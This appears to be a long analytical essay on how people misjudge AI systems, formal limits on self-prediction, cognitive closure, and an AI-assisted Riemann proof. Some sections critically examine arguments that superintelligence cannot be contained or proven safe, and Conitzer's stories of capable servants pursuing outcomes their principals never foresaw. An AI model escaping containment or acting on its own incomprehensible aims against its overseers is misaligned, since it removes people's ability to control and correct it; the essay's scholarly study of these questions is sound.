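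| Final decision | AI with a name that "typed" its answers | AI presented as a "black box" |
|---|---|---|
| Humans for easy problems, AI for hard ones (best) | 55% | 73% |
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |

Making the AI seem less human helped people see that it had a different pattern of strengths. The mistake had little effect in this case, since giving all 20 problems to the AI would lower the expected number of correct answers from 14.4 to 13.2.

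Projection can also lead people to reject a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some failures by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. The answers were equally useless, but some were stranger than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice about where to install it is a more understandable mistake than advice about baby food. Of the parents who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so strange mistakes were a poor reason to reject it. Strange mistakes may also be safer than plausible ones, because a parent can spot them at once.

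These participants had a roughly correct idea of what people find hard or understandable. They went wrong by applying it to a system it did not describe, so better self-knowledge would not have helped them much. Projection does sometimes work, though. According to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people can often predict when image-recognition software will make a mistake, although some of its mistakes are puzzling. Blurred pictures and bad lighting cause trouble for both people and software.

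### When a better model misleads its users

A model can answer more questions correctly than another and still be less useful to people if they misjudge where it will fail. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) imagine two models that are perfect at arithmetic. One can do nothing else. The other can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus will trust it with single-variable problems and get wrong answers. The same user would give the first model only arithmetic and get right answers.

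To find out how people generalise, researchers asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. When people did generalise, their expectations could be badly wrong. Seeing Llama-2 70B correctly work out which position a footballer was playing after some swaps made people more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

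The researchers then estimated how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models. Let *b* be a person's confidence that the model will answer a question correctly, and let α be how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss out on a right one. The person's loss is 1 − *b* if the model is right and α*b* if it is wrong. The score compares this with the most they could have lost:

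score = 1 − (average loss ÷ largest possible average loss)

| Model | Score when both mistakes are equally bad (α = 1) | Score when trusting a wrong answer is 99 times worse (α = 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when both mistakes were equally bad and worst when wrong answers were very harmful. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. This makes sense because people have more reason to trust a model that is usually right, even on the questions it will get wrong.

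The result is weaker than it sounds. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and people would have given every model roughly a 60% chance of getting those right. The differences between models are tiny and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so GPT-4's last place could be due to chance. The beliefs are also estimates from a small language model that the researchers trained on the survey. Finally, the score measures a share of the possible loss, so it doesn't show that someone who trusted GPT-4 and Alpaca equally would have received fewer wrong answers from GPT-4.

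### Misjudging work done with AI

People can also misjudge how much an AI system will help them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, had 836 people do short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists, either alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window. Another 401 people predicted how long the tasks would take. On average, they predicted unaided times to within three seconds but underestimated AI-assisted times by 58 seconds. They expected AI to save more than a minute, but it saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks and nothing on the easy ones.

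Yu and colleagues suggest that people have privileged access to their own thinking but not to the workings of a language model. Their data don't fit this explanation well. GPT-4o took less than three seconds to respond, and people spent nearly all the rest of the time writing prompts and reading answers, so the inaccurate predictions were mostly wrong about human behaviour. The accurate predictions didn't require privileged access either. Different people made the predictions and did the tasks, so a good idea of how long such tasks usually take would have been enough.

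A better explanation may be that people judge time partly by effort, so they expect work that feels easy to be quick. People who used AI rated the tasks 0.6 points less effortful on a seven-point scale, even though they were usually no faster. Misjudging time in this way would be a real failure of self-knowledge, and using AI more doesn't seem to correct it, since people who often used AI were no better at predicting how long the tasks would take.

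People can misjudge how much AI tools help them even after using the tools, though timing their work might correct the error. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes a trial by the evaluation group METR in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards the programmers still believed they had saved time. Coding tools have improved greatly since that trial, so they may well no longer slow programmers down.

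Qi and Wang use a mathematical model to show how such mistakes could matter more as AI improves. In their model, workers who overrate an AI system put too little effort into each project, and the resulting loss can outweigh the gain from a better system. They have not tested the model on real workers.

### Generalising from famous results

In August 2026 many people believed that AI was especially good at finding mathematical counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim. The mathematician Timothy Gowers examined this belief in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026). He observed that almost all the most famous problems language models had solved were solved by finding counterexamples, although the models could also prove difficult theorems.

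He pointed out that it is surprisingly hard to say what counts as a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number above a certain size is the sum of three primes. Every mathematician would call this a theorem, but it could also be described as a counterexample to the claim that there are always larger odd numbers that are not the sum of three primes.

Later evidence did not support the belief that AI mainly excels at finding counterexamples. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. This figure alone doesn't show whether AI favours counterexamples, because human mathematicians find them too. But djbinder found no support for the belief in a December analysis.

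People who held this belief had generalised from a few famous results, when few others were available. They had not misread their own minds, and perfect self-knowledge would not have told them what the next few hundred results would look like.

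## Can a mind predict itself?

The experiments on stockings and photographs measured how well people know themselves, and another kind of mind might do better. But some philosophers and mathematicians have argued for limits on self-prediction that would apply to any mind, even a machine with a complete copy of its own program. Many of them use diagonal arguments, which construct a case where a prediction is false because it was made.

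### The two-button machine

A machine can be programmed to announce which of two buttons it is about to press, and then to press the other one. No announcement it makes can be correct, because announcing "left" makes it press right and announcing "right" makes it press left.

A faster processor or more information would not help. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, stress that such a machine needs no free will and may be completely deterministic. Suppose it announces "left" whenever it can't find a correct answer. An engineer who has read the program can predict that it will then press right. The machine could work this out too, but it couldn't announce it correctly.

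The engineer may lose her advantage if the machine defies her predictions too. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes red when told it will flash green, and vice versa. An outsider can still predict what the box will do by keeping the prediction secret. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described a case in which secrecy is not enough, because the subject has the same information and reasoning ability as the predictor and so can work out the prediction and defy it.

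Self-prediction is not always impossible, though. It depends on how the announcement affects the action:

| What the machine does | Correct announcements |
|---|---|
| Presses the button it did not announce | None |
| Presses the button it announced | Either |
| Always presses left | "Left" |

If a subject learns a prediction *P* about what it will do, *P* can be correct only if *P* = *f*(*P*), where *f*(*P*) is what the subject does after learning *P*.

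### Telling people what they will do

Rummens and Cuypers think this equation usually has no solution. But when a prediction can take many values and affects its subject only a little, a solution may be easy to find. In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1959) imagines a scientist who can see everything in a man's brain and writes down what will happen next. If the note is about the man's breathing, reading it may change how fast he breathes, but the scientist can allow for this. Suppose a man who reads "you will take *r* breaths a minute" takes 12 + *r*/4. The scientist can write "16", and the man will take 16.

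MacKay argued that a scientist can't give a man a note that accurately describes the part of his brain that takes in the note, because reading it would change that part. The scientist's description could be right as long as he kept it to himself, but the man would be wrong to believe it. The argument doesn't hold for every partial description, since a note that reads "you are about to think of an elephant" comes true when the man reads it. It is more convincing for a complete description of the brain.

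MacKay thought that nobody could be wrong to believe a true statement, so he concluded that the scientist's description can't count as true. Rummens and Cuypers object that on this view no statement about a person's future actions would be true or false. "Tom has never heard of Ouagadougou" is an everyday counterexample, since it can be true even though Tom would make it false by reading it. MacKay's argument shows only that an accurate prediction may be useless to the person it is about.

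The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no machine can fully predict its own future. According to Rummens and Cuypers, two of his three arguments were that a physical predictor can't describe its own act of describing and can't contain enough information about itself. A map of everything in a room has a similar problem if it hangs in that room. It has to show itself, including the smaller map within it, and so on, until the copies are too small to draw.

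Popper's other argument used the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can't prove some true statements, or its own consistency. Popper argued that a computer therefore can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could make the computer return an error message to all such questions, and the computer could easily predict that.

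The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that the human mind is not a machine, because a mathematician can see the truth of a statement that a given machine can't prove. But she knows the statement is true only if she knows that the machine's reasoning is consistent, and nobody has shown that people could know this about a system as complicated as their own minds. Even if their arguments succeeded, they would not settle whether a mind can predict itself, because failing to prove a statement is different from failing to predict which button one will press.

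### Observers inside the system they observe

A mind may not be able to know even its present state completely. In *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995), Thomas Breuer proved that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that in classical physics, this is because the observer can vary in fewer ways than the whole system. Suppose a machine records its observations with three on–off switches, which allow eight records. If those switches belong to a system of five, which can be in any of 32 combinations, some combinations must share a record, and the machine can't tell them apart. A bigger memory wouldn't help, because it would also enlarge the system the machine is trying to know.

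*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) proves a related theorem that severely restricts self-observation in physical systems. A second observer may be able to check the first, but the second then faces the same problem about itself, as *Undecidable classical properties of observers* points out. These limits apply to complete and perfect knowledge. A woman who can't distinguish every state of her brain can still know that she is hungry, because many different brain states go with hunger and she doesn't need to tell them apart.

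Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, extended the diagonal argument from devices that predict to those that also observe or remember. He treats each device as answering a yes-or-no question. A device can infer a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, if for every possible value it can be set up so that it is guaranteed to answer "Is this the value?" correctly. No device can infer everything. For example, none can correctly answer "Is your answer to this question 'no'?", because answering "yes" makes "no" the correct answer, and vice versa.

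In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future from complete knowledge of the present. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, argues that no such intellect could exist inside the universe it predicts, even if that universe were finite and deterministic. Adding a second intellect to handle the questions the first gets wrong would not help, because the two together would count as one device, which would have its own unanswerable question.

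Wolpert also proved that two devices can't both infer each other if each can be asked any question regardless of what the other is asked. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice will answer "yes", while Alice has to say whether Bob will answer "no". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. One of them may still be able to predict the other every time.

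Wolpert's theorems show little about foresight because they apply even to a device that answers after the event or receives the correct value as part of its input. The device fails because the question is about its own answer. It might still answer every question about the weather correctly.

### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a limit on self-prediction to argue that nobody can prove that a highly intelligent AI system is safe. By a safety-prediction algorithm they mean a procedure for predicting whether running a system will lead to acceptable outcomes. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue as follows:

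1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If there were a safety-prediction algorithm for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could use it to predict with certainty the results of any deliberation that affects whether it will behave acceptably.
3. Therefore, no such algorithm exists.

They don't try to prove the first premise but find it intuitive, because the result of deliberating depends on how the reasons weigh up, and nobody can know this without weighing them. They accept that a scientist with a detailed enough brain scan might predict whether a man will choose pasta or ratatouille. But this method would not help the man himself, because working out his choice from his brain states would take far more computation than choosing. According to *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999), Popper similarly held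 that nobody inside the world can completely predict the growth of knowledge, because someone who could say today exactly what she will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it.

The premise is plausible for hard decisions, but people can sometimes predict the result of their reasoning by a shorter method. A pupil about to add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time can use a formula to predict that she will get 5,050 if she makes no mistakes. Diagonal arguments don't support the premise much, because a system that learns it will behave acceptably may then do so. At most, these arguments show that a system can't predict every one of its deliberations. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need the stronger claim that it can't predict the ones that matter for safety.

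A safety guarantee may not require predicting a system's deliberation. A chess program that can output only legal moves will never send an email, whatever it concludes about the position. Anyone who has checked its code can know this, and so could the program if it were intelligent enough. Such a guarantee is much harder to get for a system that writes and runs its own code or talks to people.

The second premise depends on the assumption that the algorithm must be simpler than the system. If it is, an intelligent system should be able to run it and skip the deliberation. But checking a program can take far more computation than running it. The algorithm might even run a complete copy of the system in isolation on the same inputs. An outsider could use this to predict what the original was going to do, but it would not give the system a shortcut, because the copy would have to go through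 the same deliberation.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such a complex predictor might itself be intelligent, and people would then need another algorithm to predict it. This is a good objection to running a copy, but it is weaker against a program that mechanically checks an enormous number of possibilities, because that can be done without intelligence. They regard a predictor of this kind as pure speculation, and nobody has built one for a highly capable AI system.

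The argument's main limitation is that it applies only to predictions made with certainty. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that it doesn't rule out merely probable predictions, which people often make about themselves. For example, without thinking it through, someone can be fairly confident that he won't have ice cream for dinner. Outside observers can't predict physical systems with certainty either, so if safety required certainty, even bridges wouldn't count as safe. Ismael points out that even in a deterministic universe, what happens next depends on everything that could affect it. According to the theory of relativity, some of those influences can't have reached the predictor yet.

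Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the stakes are too high to rely on probabilities without a proven margin of error. This is a serious reason for caution, but it has nothing to do with self-prediction. They also appeal to the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. They take it to mean that anything that controls an AI system must have the same structure as that system, and so would be just as hard to predict. But Conant and Ashby proved only that the simplest of the best possible regulators responds in a fixed way to each state of the system it regulates. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 20°C responds in a fixed way, but it contains nothing like a copy of the room.

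### The halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, give a more rigorous argument, which does not involve a system predicting itself. It relies on Alan Turing's proof in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The usual textbook proof resembles the two-button machine. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that consults it about itself and then does the opposite. Alfonseca and colleagues reason from Turing's result to a conclusion about safety:

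1. Suppose a procedure could tell, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* that can't affect the outside world. Write a new program that first runs *T* and then harms people.
3. The new program harms people if *T* stops, and otherwise it does not.
4. The procedure could therefore tell whether any such *T* stops, which Turing proved impossible.
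5. Therefore, no such procedure exists.

They also assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and conclude that no algorithm can reliably stop it from causing harm while allowing everything harmless.

The proof rules out a single method that works for all programs, but not a method for a particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the existential risk research centre CSER, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, whose behaviour is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, makes the same point about Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to other questions about what programs compute. Fox adds that Rice's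 theorem doesn't cover every question about how a program works. For example, one can always count the internal states in a Turing machine's description.

CSER also suggests that engineers could design an AI system so that it does not run arbitrary programs. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the proof doesn't rule out methods for particular systems, but reply that nobody has a promising way to design such a system. They think the ability to run any program probably comes with high intelligence, and note that language models can run any program if they have external memory. But this ability doesn't make everything a system does unpredictable. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and people can still predict what its calculator will do.

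A cautious checker could avoid the halting problem by approving only programs it can prove harmless. It would reject the program in step 2 without finding out whether *T* stops. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment excludes this solution because the checker must allow every harmless program. In practice, a cautious checker might also reject almost every useful system. Alfonseca and colleagues note that engineers have used mathematical proofs to verify software for tasks such as train scheduling, but argue that these techniques wouldn't work for a superintelligence that responds to the state of the whole world. They accept that an approximate method might still have an arbitrarily small error rate.

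### When a prediction changes what it predicts

The formal results limit exact, complete or guaranteed prediction. Unlike Vinge's principle, the diagonal arguments don't depend on which mind is smarter. A child who understands the two-button machine can say which button it will press after any announcement, while even the most intelligent machine running that program could never correctly announce its own choice. These arguments also don't explain why Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers didn't know that position affected their choices, since any of the shoppers could have learned this from the study's results.

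Predictors are part of the world they predict, which matters more in some cases than in others. Ismael observes that people can ignore this when they forecast the tides, but an election forecast can change who turns out to vote. Predicting one's own decisions is especially awkward, because thinking about what one will do is often part of deciding what to do. People can still make good approximate predictions from their past behaviour. A man who has skipped breakfast on 95 of the last 100 working days can expect to skip it tomorrow without going through his reasons again. A colleague who has noticed the same pattern can predict this equally well, and if she doesn't tell him her prediction, it won't prompt him to eat breakfast to prove her wrong.

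## Could some minds be beyond human understanding?

The limits on self-prediction apply to any mind. Some philosophers think that human minds also have limits of their own, and that people could never form the concepts needed to understand some subjects. Colin McGinn named this condition cognitive closure in 1989. If a more intelligent being thought in concepts closed to us, we could watch it for centuries and still not understand what it was doing.

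### The argument from biology

Rats can learn many mazes, but the linguist Noam Chomsky points out that no rat learns a maze that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction. More practice doesn't help, because rats can't form the concept of a prime number. Chomsky expects human understanding to have similar gaps. The genes that enable a human embryo to grow arms also prevent it from growing wings, and he thinks the inborn structure of the brain likewise enables and limits thought. He calls the questions humans could answer "problems" and the rest "mysteries".

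McGinn's main example of a mystery is how the brain produces consciousness. He is confident that some natural property of the brain explains it, but argues that people can't form a concept of this property. Introspection reveals consciousness but not the brain. We perceive the brain only as an object in space, and nothing we observe there would lead us to the missing property. A critic can reply that physicists have the concept of an electron, though nobody has seen one or found one by introspection. McGinn answers that people form such concepts by analogy with things they can see, and that no such analogy would lead from brain tissue to consciousness.

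*What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022) extends the argument from biology to all of science and mathematics. Brains use a lot of energy, so Wolpert expects natural selection to have given our ancestors little more intelligence than they needed to survive on the savannah. We would then lack any ability that was useless there, even if a complete science required it. But this reasoning also seems to predict that humans can't do particle physics. Wolpert recognises this problem and suggests that tools and culture have greatly extended our ancestors' abilities, perhaps without adding any wholly new kind of ability.

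He also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Every other species lacks the abilities needed to understand all of reality. According to a rule that Laplace devised, if all *n* cases observed so far have some property, the probability that the next one has it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With billions of species, the rule makes it almost certain that humans lack these abilities too. But the same calculation would make it almost certain that humans can't do algebra, because no other species can.

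Wolpert's most original argument concerns the form of mathematics. Every proof, like every human sentence, is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. He finds it suspicious that a form of communication that evolved for conversation should also be just what we need to describe reality. An ant might think the same of scent trails. Mathematicians do study infinitely long sentences, but Wolpert replies that their papers are finite and can only refer to such sentences. Still, a finite description may be enough to understand a good deal about something infinite. For example, a short proof shows that there are infinitely many prime numbers, even though nobody can write them all down.

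Wolpert distinguishes what we can't know from what we can't conceive of. We will never know how many cells a particular dinosaur had, but we can conceive of the number. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't conceive of a question. He asks whether understanding reality might require something that is as basic as a question but that humans can't conceive of.

### Nine-year-olds and ants

Nagel illustrates this possibility in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) with people who have a permanent mental age of nine and can never understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. If everyone were like this, the equations would still be true. Someone in that world who suspected that there were truths nobody like him could understand would be right, although he couldn't name one. Nagel suggests that we may be in the same position relative to higher beings, whether or not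 any exist.

The example shows that cognitive closure is a coherent idea, but it doesn't show that humans are closed to anything. Nagel stipulates that these people can't learn the equations, whereas most nine-year-olds could learn them in time. The dispute is over whether adult humans are more like Nagel's people or ordinary nine-year-olds.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer applies a similar comparison to AI. He argues that a superintelligence would probably have options that people could not have thought of, and that human concepts would fit them awkwardly at best. He can't give an example, because a human would have thought of any option he could describe. Instead, he imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them.

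In one of Conitzer's stories, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten the ants, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the ants' colonies to have more to kill. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they can't understand what a farm is. In another story, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can lead an ant infected with a fungus away from its colony, but they may not develop a drug against the fungus, and many colonies collapse. In a third, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood space travel. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, since ants that understood space travel would be very different from real ants.

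Nobody could give an example of an inconceivable option even if some existed, so the lack of examples isn't evidence either way. Conitzer therefore needs another reason to think that a superintelligence would be as far above us as we are above ants. He considers that language, culture and help from AI might let people understand everything that matters, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident of this. He points out that after a century, people still have no good intuitive understanding of quantum physics. This is weak evidence that anything is beyond human understanding, because physicists can state the theory, teach it and use it to make accurate predictions, while ants can do nothing comparable with the idea of a farm.

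An option that nobody has thought of is different from one that nobody could grasp, and only the second would involve cognitive closure. A medieval doctor would not have thought of vaccination, but someone could have explained the basic idea to him in an afternoon. Conitzer's argument that people may fail to give a superintelligence sensible instructions applies to both kinds of option, because people have to give the instructions beforehand.

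### Could we recognise a mind we can't interpret?

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that the idea of a completely alien way of thinking made no sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argues that we can treat noises as speech only if we can work out what the speaker means and believes. To do this, we have to assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true by our own standards. If no interpretation works, we have no more reason to call the noises speech than to call the rustling of leaves speech. Davidson also thought that only creatures with language have thoughts, so on his view we would have no grounds for saying that whatever made the noises has a mind.

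Davidson considers a possible counterexample. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian tells us that she is translating Plutonian, a language that makes no sense to us. Her report seems to be evidence of a language beyond our understanding. Davidson replies that we would begin to wonder whether we had translated her correctly.

Even if Davidson is right about our evidence, concluding that the Plutonians have no minds requires a further premise, that nothing can be a mind unless humans could interpret it. In Nagel's imagined world, a philosopher with a mental age of nine could use the same premise to conclude, wrongly, that nobody could have thoughts beyond his understanding. A defender of Davidson might reply that a mind only has to be interpretable by someone, but then there could be minds that only other superior minds can interpret.

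Davidson's claim about evidence is also most convincing when we can't interpret a speaker at all. If a physicist visited Nagel's world, people there would understand her when she talked about the weather or asked for lunch. They could also see that the radios she designed worked. So they would have good reason to think her equations meant something. Davidson argues that when we understand a speaker only in part, we can't clearly tell whether she has different concepts or merely different beliefs. This makes it hard to say what we are missing, but we could still be missing something.

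He could add that people must know something about the physicist's aims to see that her radio is a success, so they have already begun to interpret her. This is true and supports his view that we could not recognise a completely uninterpretable mind. But a superintelligence might talk to us intelligibly about most things and still have reasons for some of its actions that we could never follow.

His argument does contain the useful warning that failing to understand something is not evidence that it is profound. Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023) describes how, in 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of the abc conjecture, a claim about how addition and multiplication are related. The proof was more than 500 pages long, and nearly all mathematicians found its new definitions and notation impossible to follow. Years later, two mathematicians translated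 large parts of it into more familiar terms and found what one of them called a "serious, unfixable gap". Mochizuki replied that they had failed to understand his work.

### Are humans universal explainers?

Dennett replied to McGinn that the comparison with animals fails. A monkey can't understand questions about electrons, so it doesn't puzzle over them. People understand questions about consciousness at least well enough to argue about them, and language lets them frame any number of new ones.

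This is a real difference between people and monkeys, but someone can understand a question without being able to understand the answer. A bright nine-year-old can understand Fermat's last theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if *n* is greater than 2, but very few adults can follow the proof. Dennett's reply also doesn't address Wolpert's worry, which is about things that people can't even ask about.

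The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that any mind can. One of his arguments goes roughly as follows:

1. With enough memory and time, a universal computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as one likes.
2. With enough paper and time, a person can carry out any computation that such a computer can.
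3. Every mind, however intelligent, is a physical process.
4. Therefore, other minds can surpass ours only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with technology.

The conclusion doesn't follow unless people can also understand whatever they can compute. A clerk who worked through Deep Blue's program by hand, day and night, at one chess position a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its calculations. Even if he arrived at its move, he might have no idea why the move was good.

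Deutsch thinks that the ability to create explanations is universal too, and that calling something forever inexplicable to us is like appealing to the supernatural. But a world could obey Maxwell's equations even if nobody in it could understand them, and nothing about that would be supernatural. Turing defined computation precisely and proved that a single machine can run every program. Nobody has a comparable definition of explanation, or a comparable proof that humans can understand every explanation.

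Deutsch could still be right. People have learned to reason about curved space and infinite sets, which were no use to our ancestors on the savannah. McGinn can point out that nobody has explained consciousness, but a question can stay open for a long time without being beyond us. The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years before a proof appeared in November 2026.

### Three barriers to understanding

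People may fail to understand something because they can't form the concepts, because there is too much of it, or because nobody has explained it well. Arguments about closure often use evidence of one of these barriers to support a claim about another.

| Barrier | Example | What can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing concepts | A rat in the prime-number maze | Teaching, if the learner is able to form the concept |
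| Too little memory or time | A proof that takes longer than a lifetime to read | Notation, computers, sharing the work, finding a shorter proof |
| Poor explanation | A proof full of definitions whose purpose nobody states | A better explanation |

Cognitive closure requires missing concepts, but a mind that lacks a concept can often acquire it. A student who has never studied calculus, for example, lacks the concept of a derivative but can learn it. If teaching works, the student's mind was not closed to the subject. It is hard to show that anyone's mind is closed to anything, because when teaching fails, the teaching may have been poor.

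Written notation largely makes up for the fact that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, which Wolpert cites as a sign of how limited we are. Definitions help too. Once mathematicians have defined "prime", they can use the word without repeating the definition, and then use it to define other things. Several people can also divide up a proof that is too long for one of them, although they may then know that every part is correct without any of them understanding the whole.

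In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that advanced AI systems will make some decisions that nobody can explain in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a system that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to grant a loan. An explanation that gives only the two most important facts is easy to follow but leaves out the other 98, while one that lists all hundred with their weights is accurate but not much use.

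This is a problem of memory and time. A loan officer could understand each of the hundred facts, and a good summary may tell her what she needs to know. Yampolskiy supports his conclusion with a proof that no method can shorten every string of symbols without losing information, because there are fewer short strings than long ones. This implies that some possible decisions have no short, exact explanation, but these may not include the decisions people care about.

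He also makes the stronger claim that people are not intelligent enough to understand certain concepts. He supports this mainly by comparing people to young children, who get a very simple story when they ask where babies come from. But these children later learn the full account. To support closure, he would need a case in which someone could never learn it.

### The Riemann proof as a test

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026. He provided no conventional written version, only 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called a kernel uses basic axioms of logic to check such a proof for gaps. A day later,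 the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People therefore knew that the proof was correct before they understood it. The mathematician Daniel Litt said that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

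Much of the difficulty in understanding the proof came from poor explanation and unnecessary length. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one of more than 175,000 files contained comments. The final argument took up only 6.6% of the code, and the rest built the tools for it. Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the main theorems did not use, but they could remove only about 8%, and the result never ran successfully. Alpöge called the code "full of garbage", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

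On 25 November, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that one, designed to be readable, has about 300,000 lines, and the other, a compact version, has 76,000, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Sernau replaced defined terms with their full definitions until the proof was one long, flat argument. He then looked for simplifications that the divisions between files had hidden, and restructured the result. Some parts needed completely new arguments.

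Shortening the proof made it easier to study but did not show that anyone had understood the argument. Claude wrote all the code and documentation for both versions, while Sernau and his colleagues mainly directed it. When they published the proof, no mathematician had read all of it.

Explanations have begun to appear. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes mathematician Michael Rubinstein's 15-step account of the basic argument. A central idea is to construct mathematical objects whose divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In a much simpler case, a positive whole number divisible by 1,000 can't be smaller than 1,000. The proof also uses elliptic curves and theta functions, which mathematicians have studied since the 19th century.

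Rubinstein's account was 265 pages and still had gaps. Two longer reconstructions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, relied heavily on AI, and by the start of December nobody had independently reviewed either in full. In WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, the mathematician Abhishek Saha said he expected mathematicians to get a readable proof down to under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

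Nothing in these accounts suggests that the proof depends on a concept humans can't form. This is partly because the Lean code builds directly only on Mathlib, which people wrote, so Claude had to define every new idea in terms people already had. Someone could still follow every definition without seeing the point of any of them. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* describes an interview, recorded before the proof appeared, in which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard imagined a billion-line proof that kept defining functions and numbers without explaining why.

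Mathematicians have made more progress in understanding some other AI proofs. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Park (2026) reports in *Automation Without Understanding* that nine mathematicians published a paper the same day, verifying the argument and restating it in ordinary mathematical language. In October OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Within weeks, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Also in October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened an Anthropic model's proof in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

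These cases show that people can understand ideas they did not find themselves, and that a proof's original length is a weak indication of how hard its ideas are. But they are poor evidence about Conitzer's inconceivable options, because mathematics is unusually favourable to human understanding. People chose these problems and could state them in their own terms. The AI systems had learned from human mathematics, and a proof does not change however long people study it. A future system acting in the world might use concepts of its own and would not have to define them in human terms.

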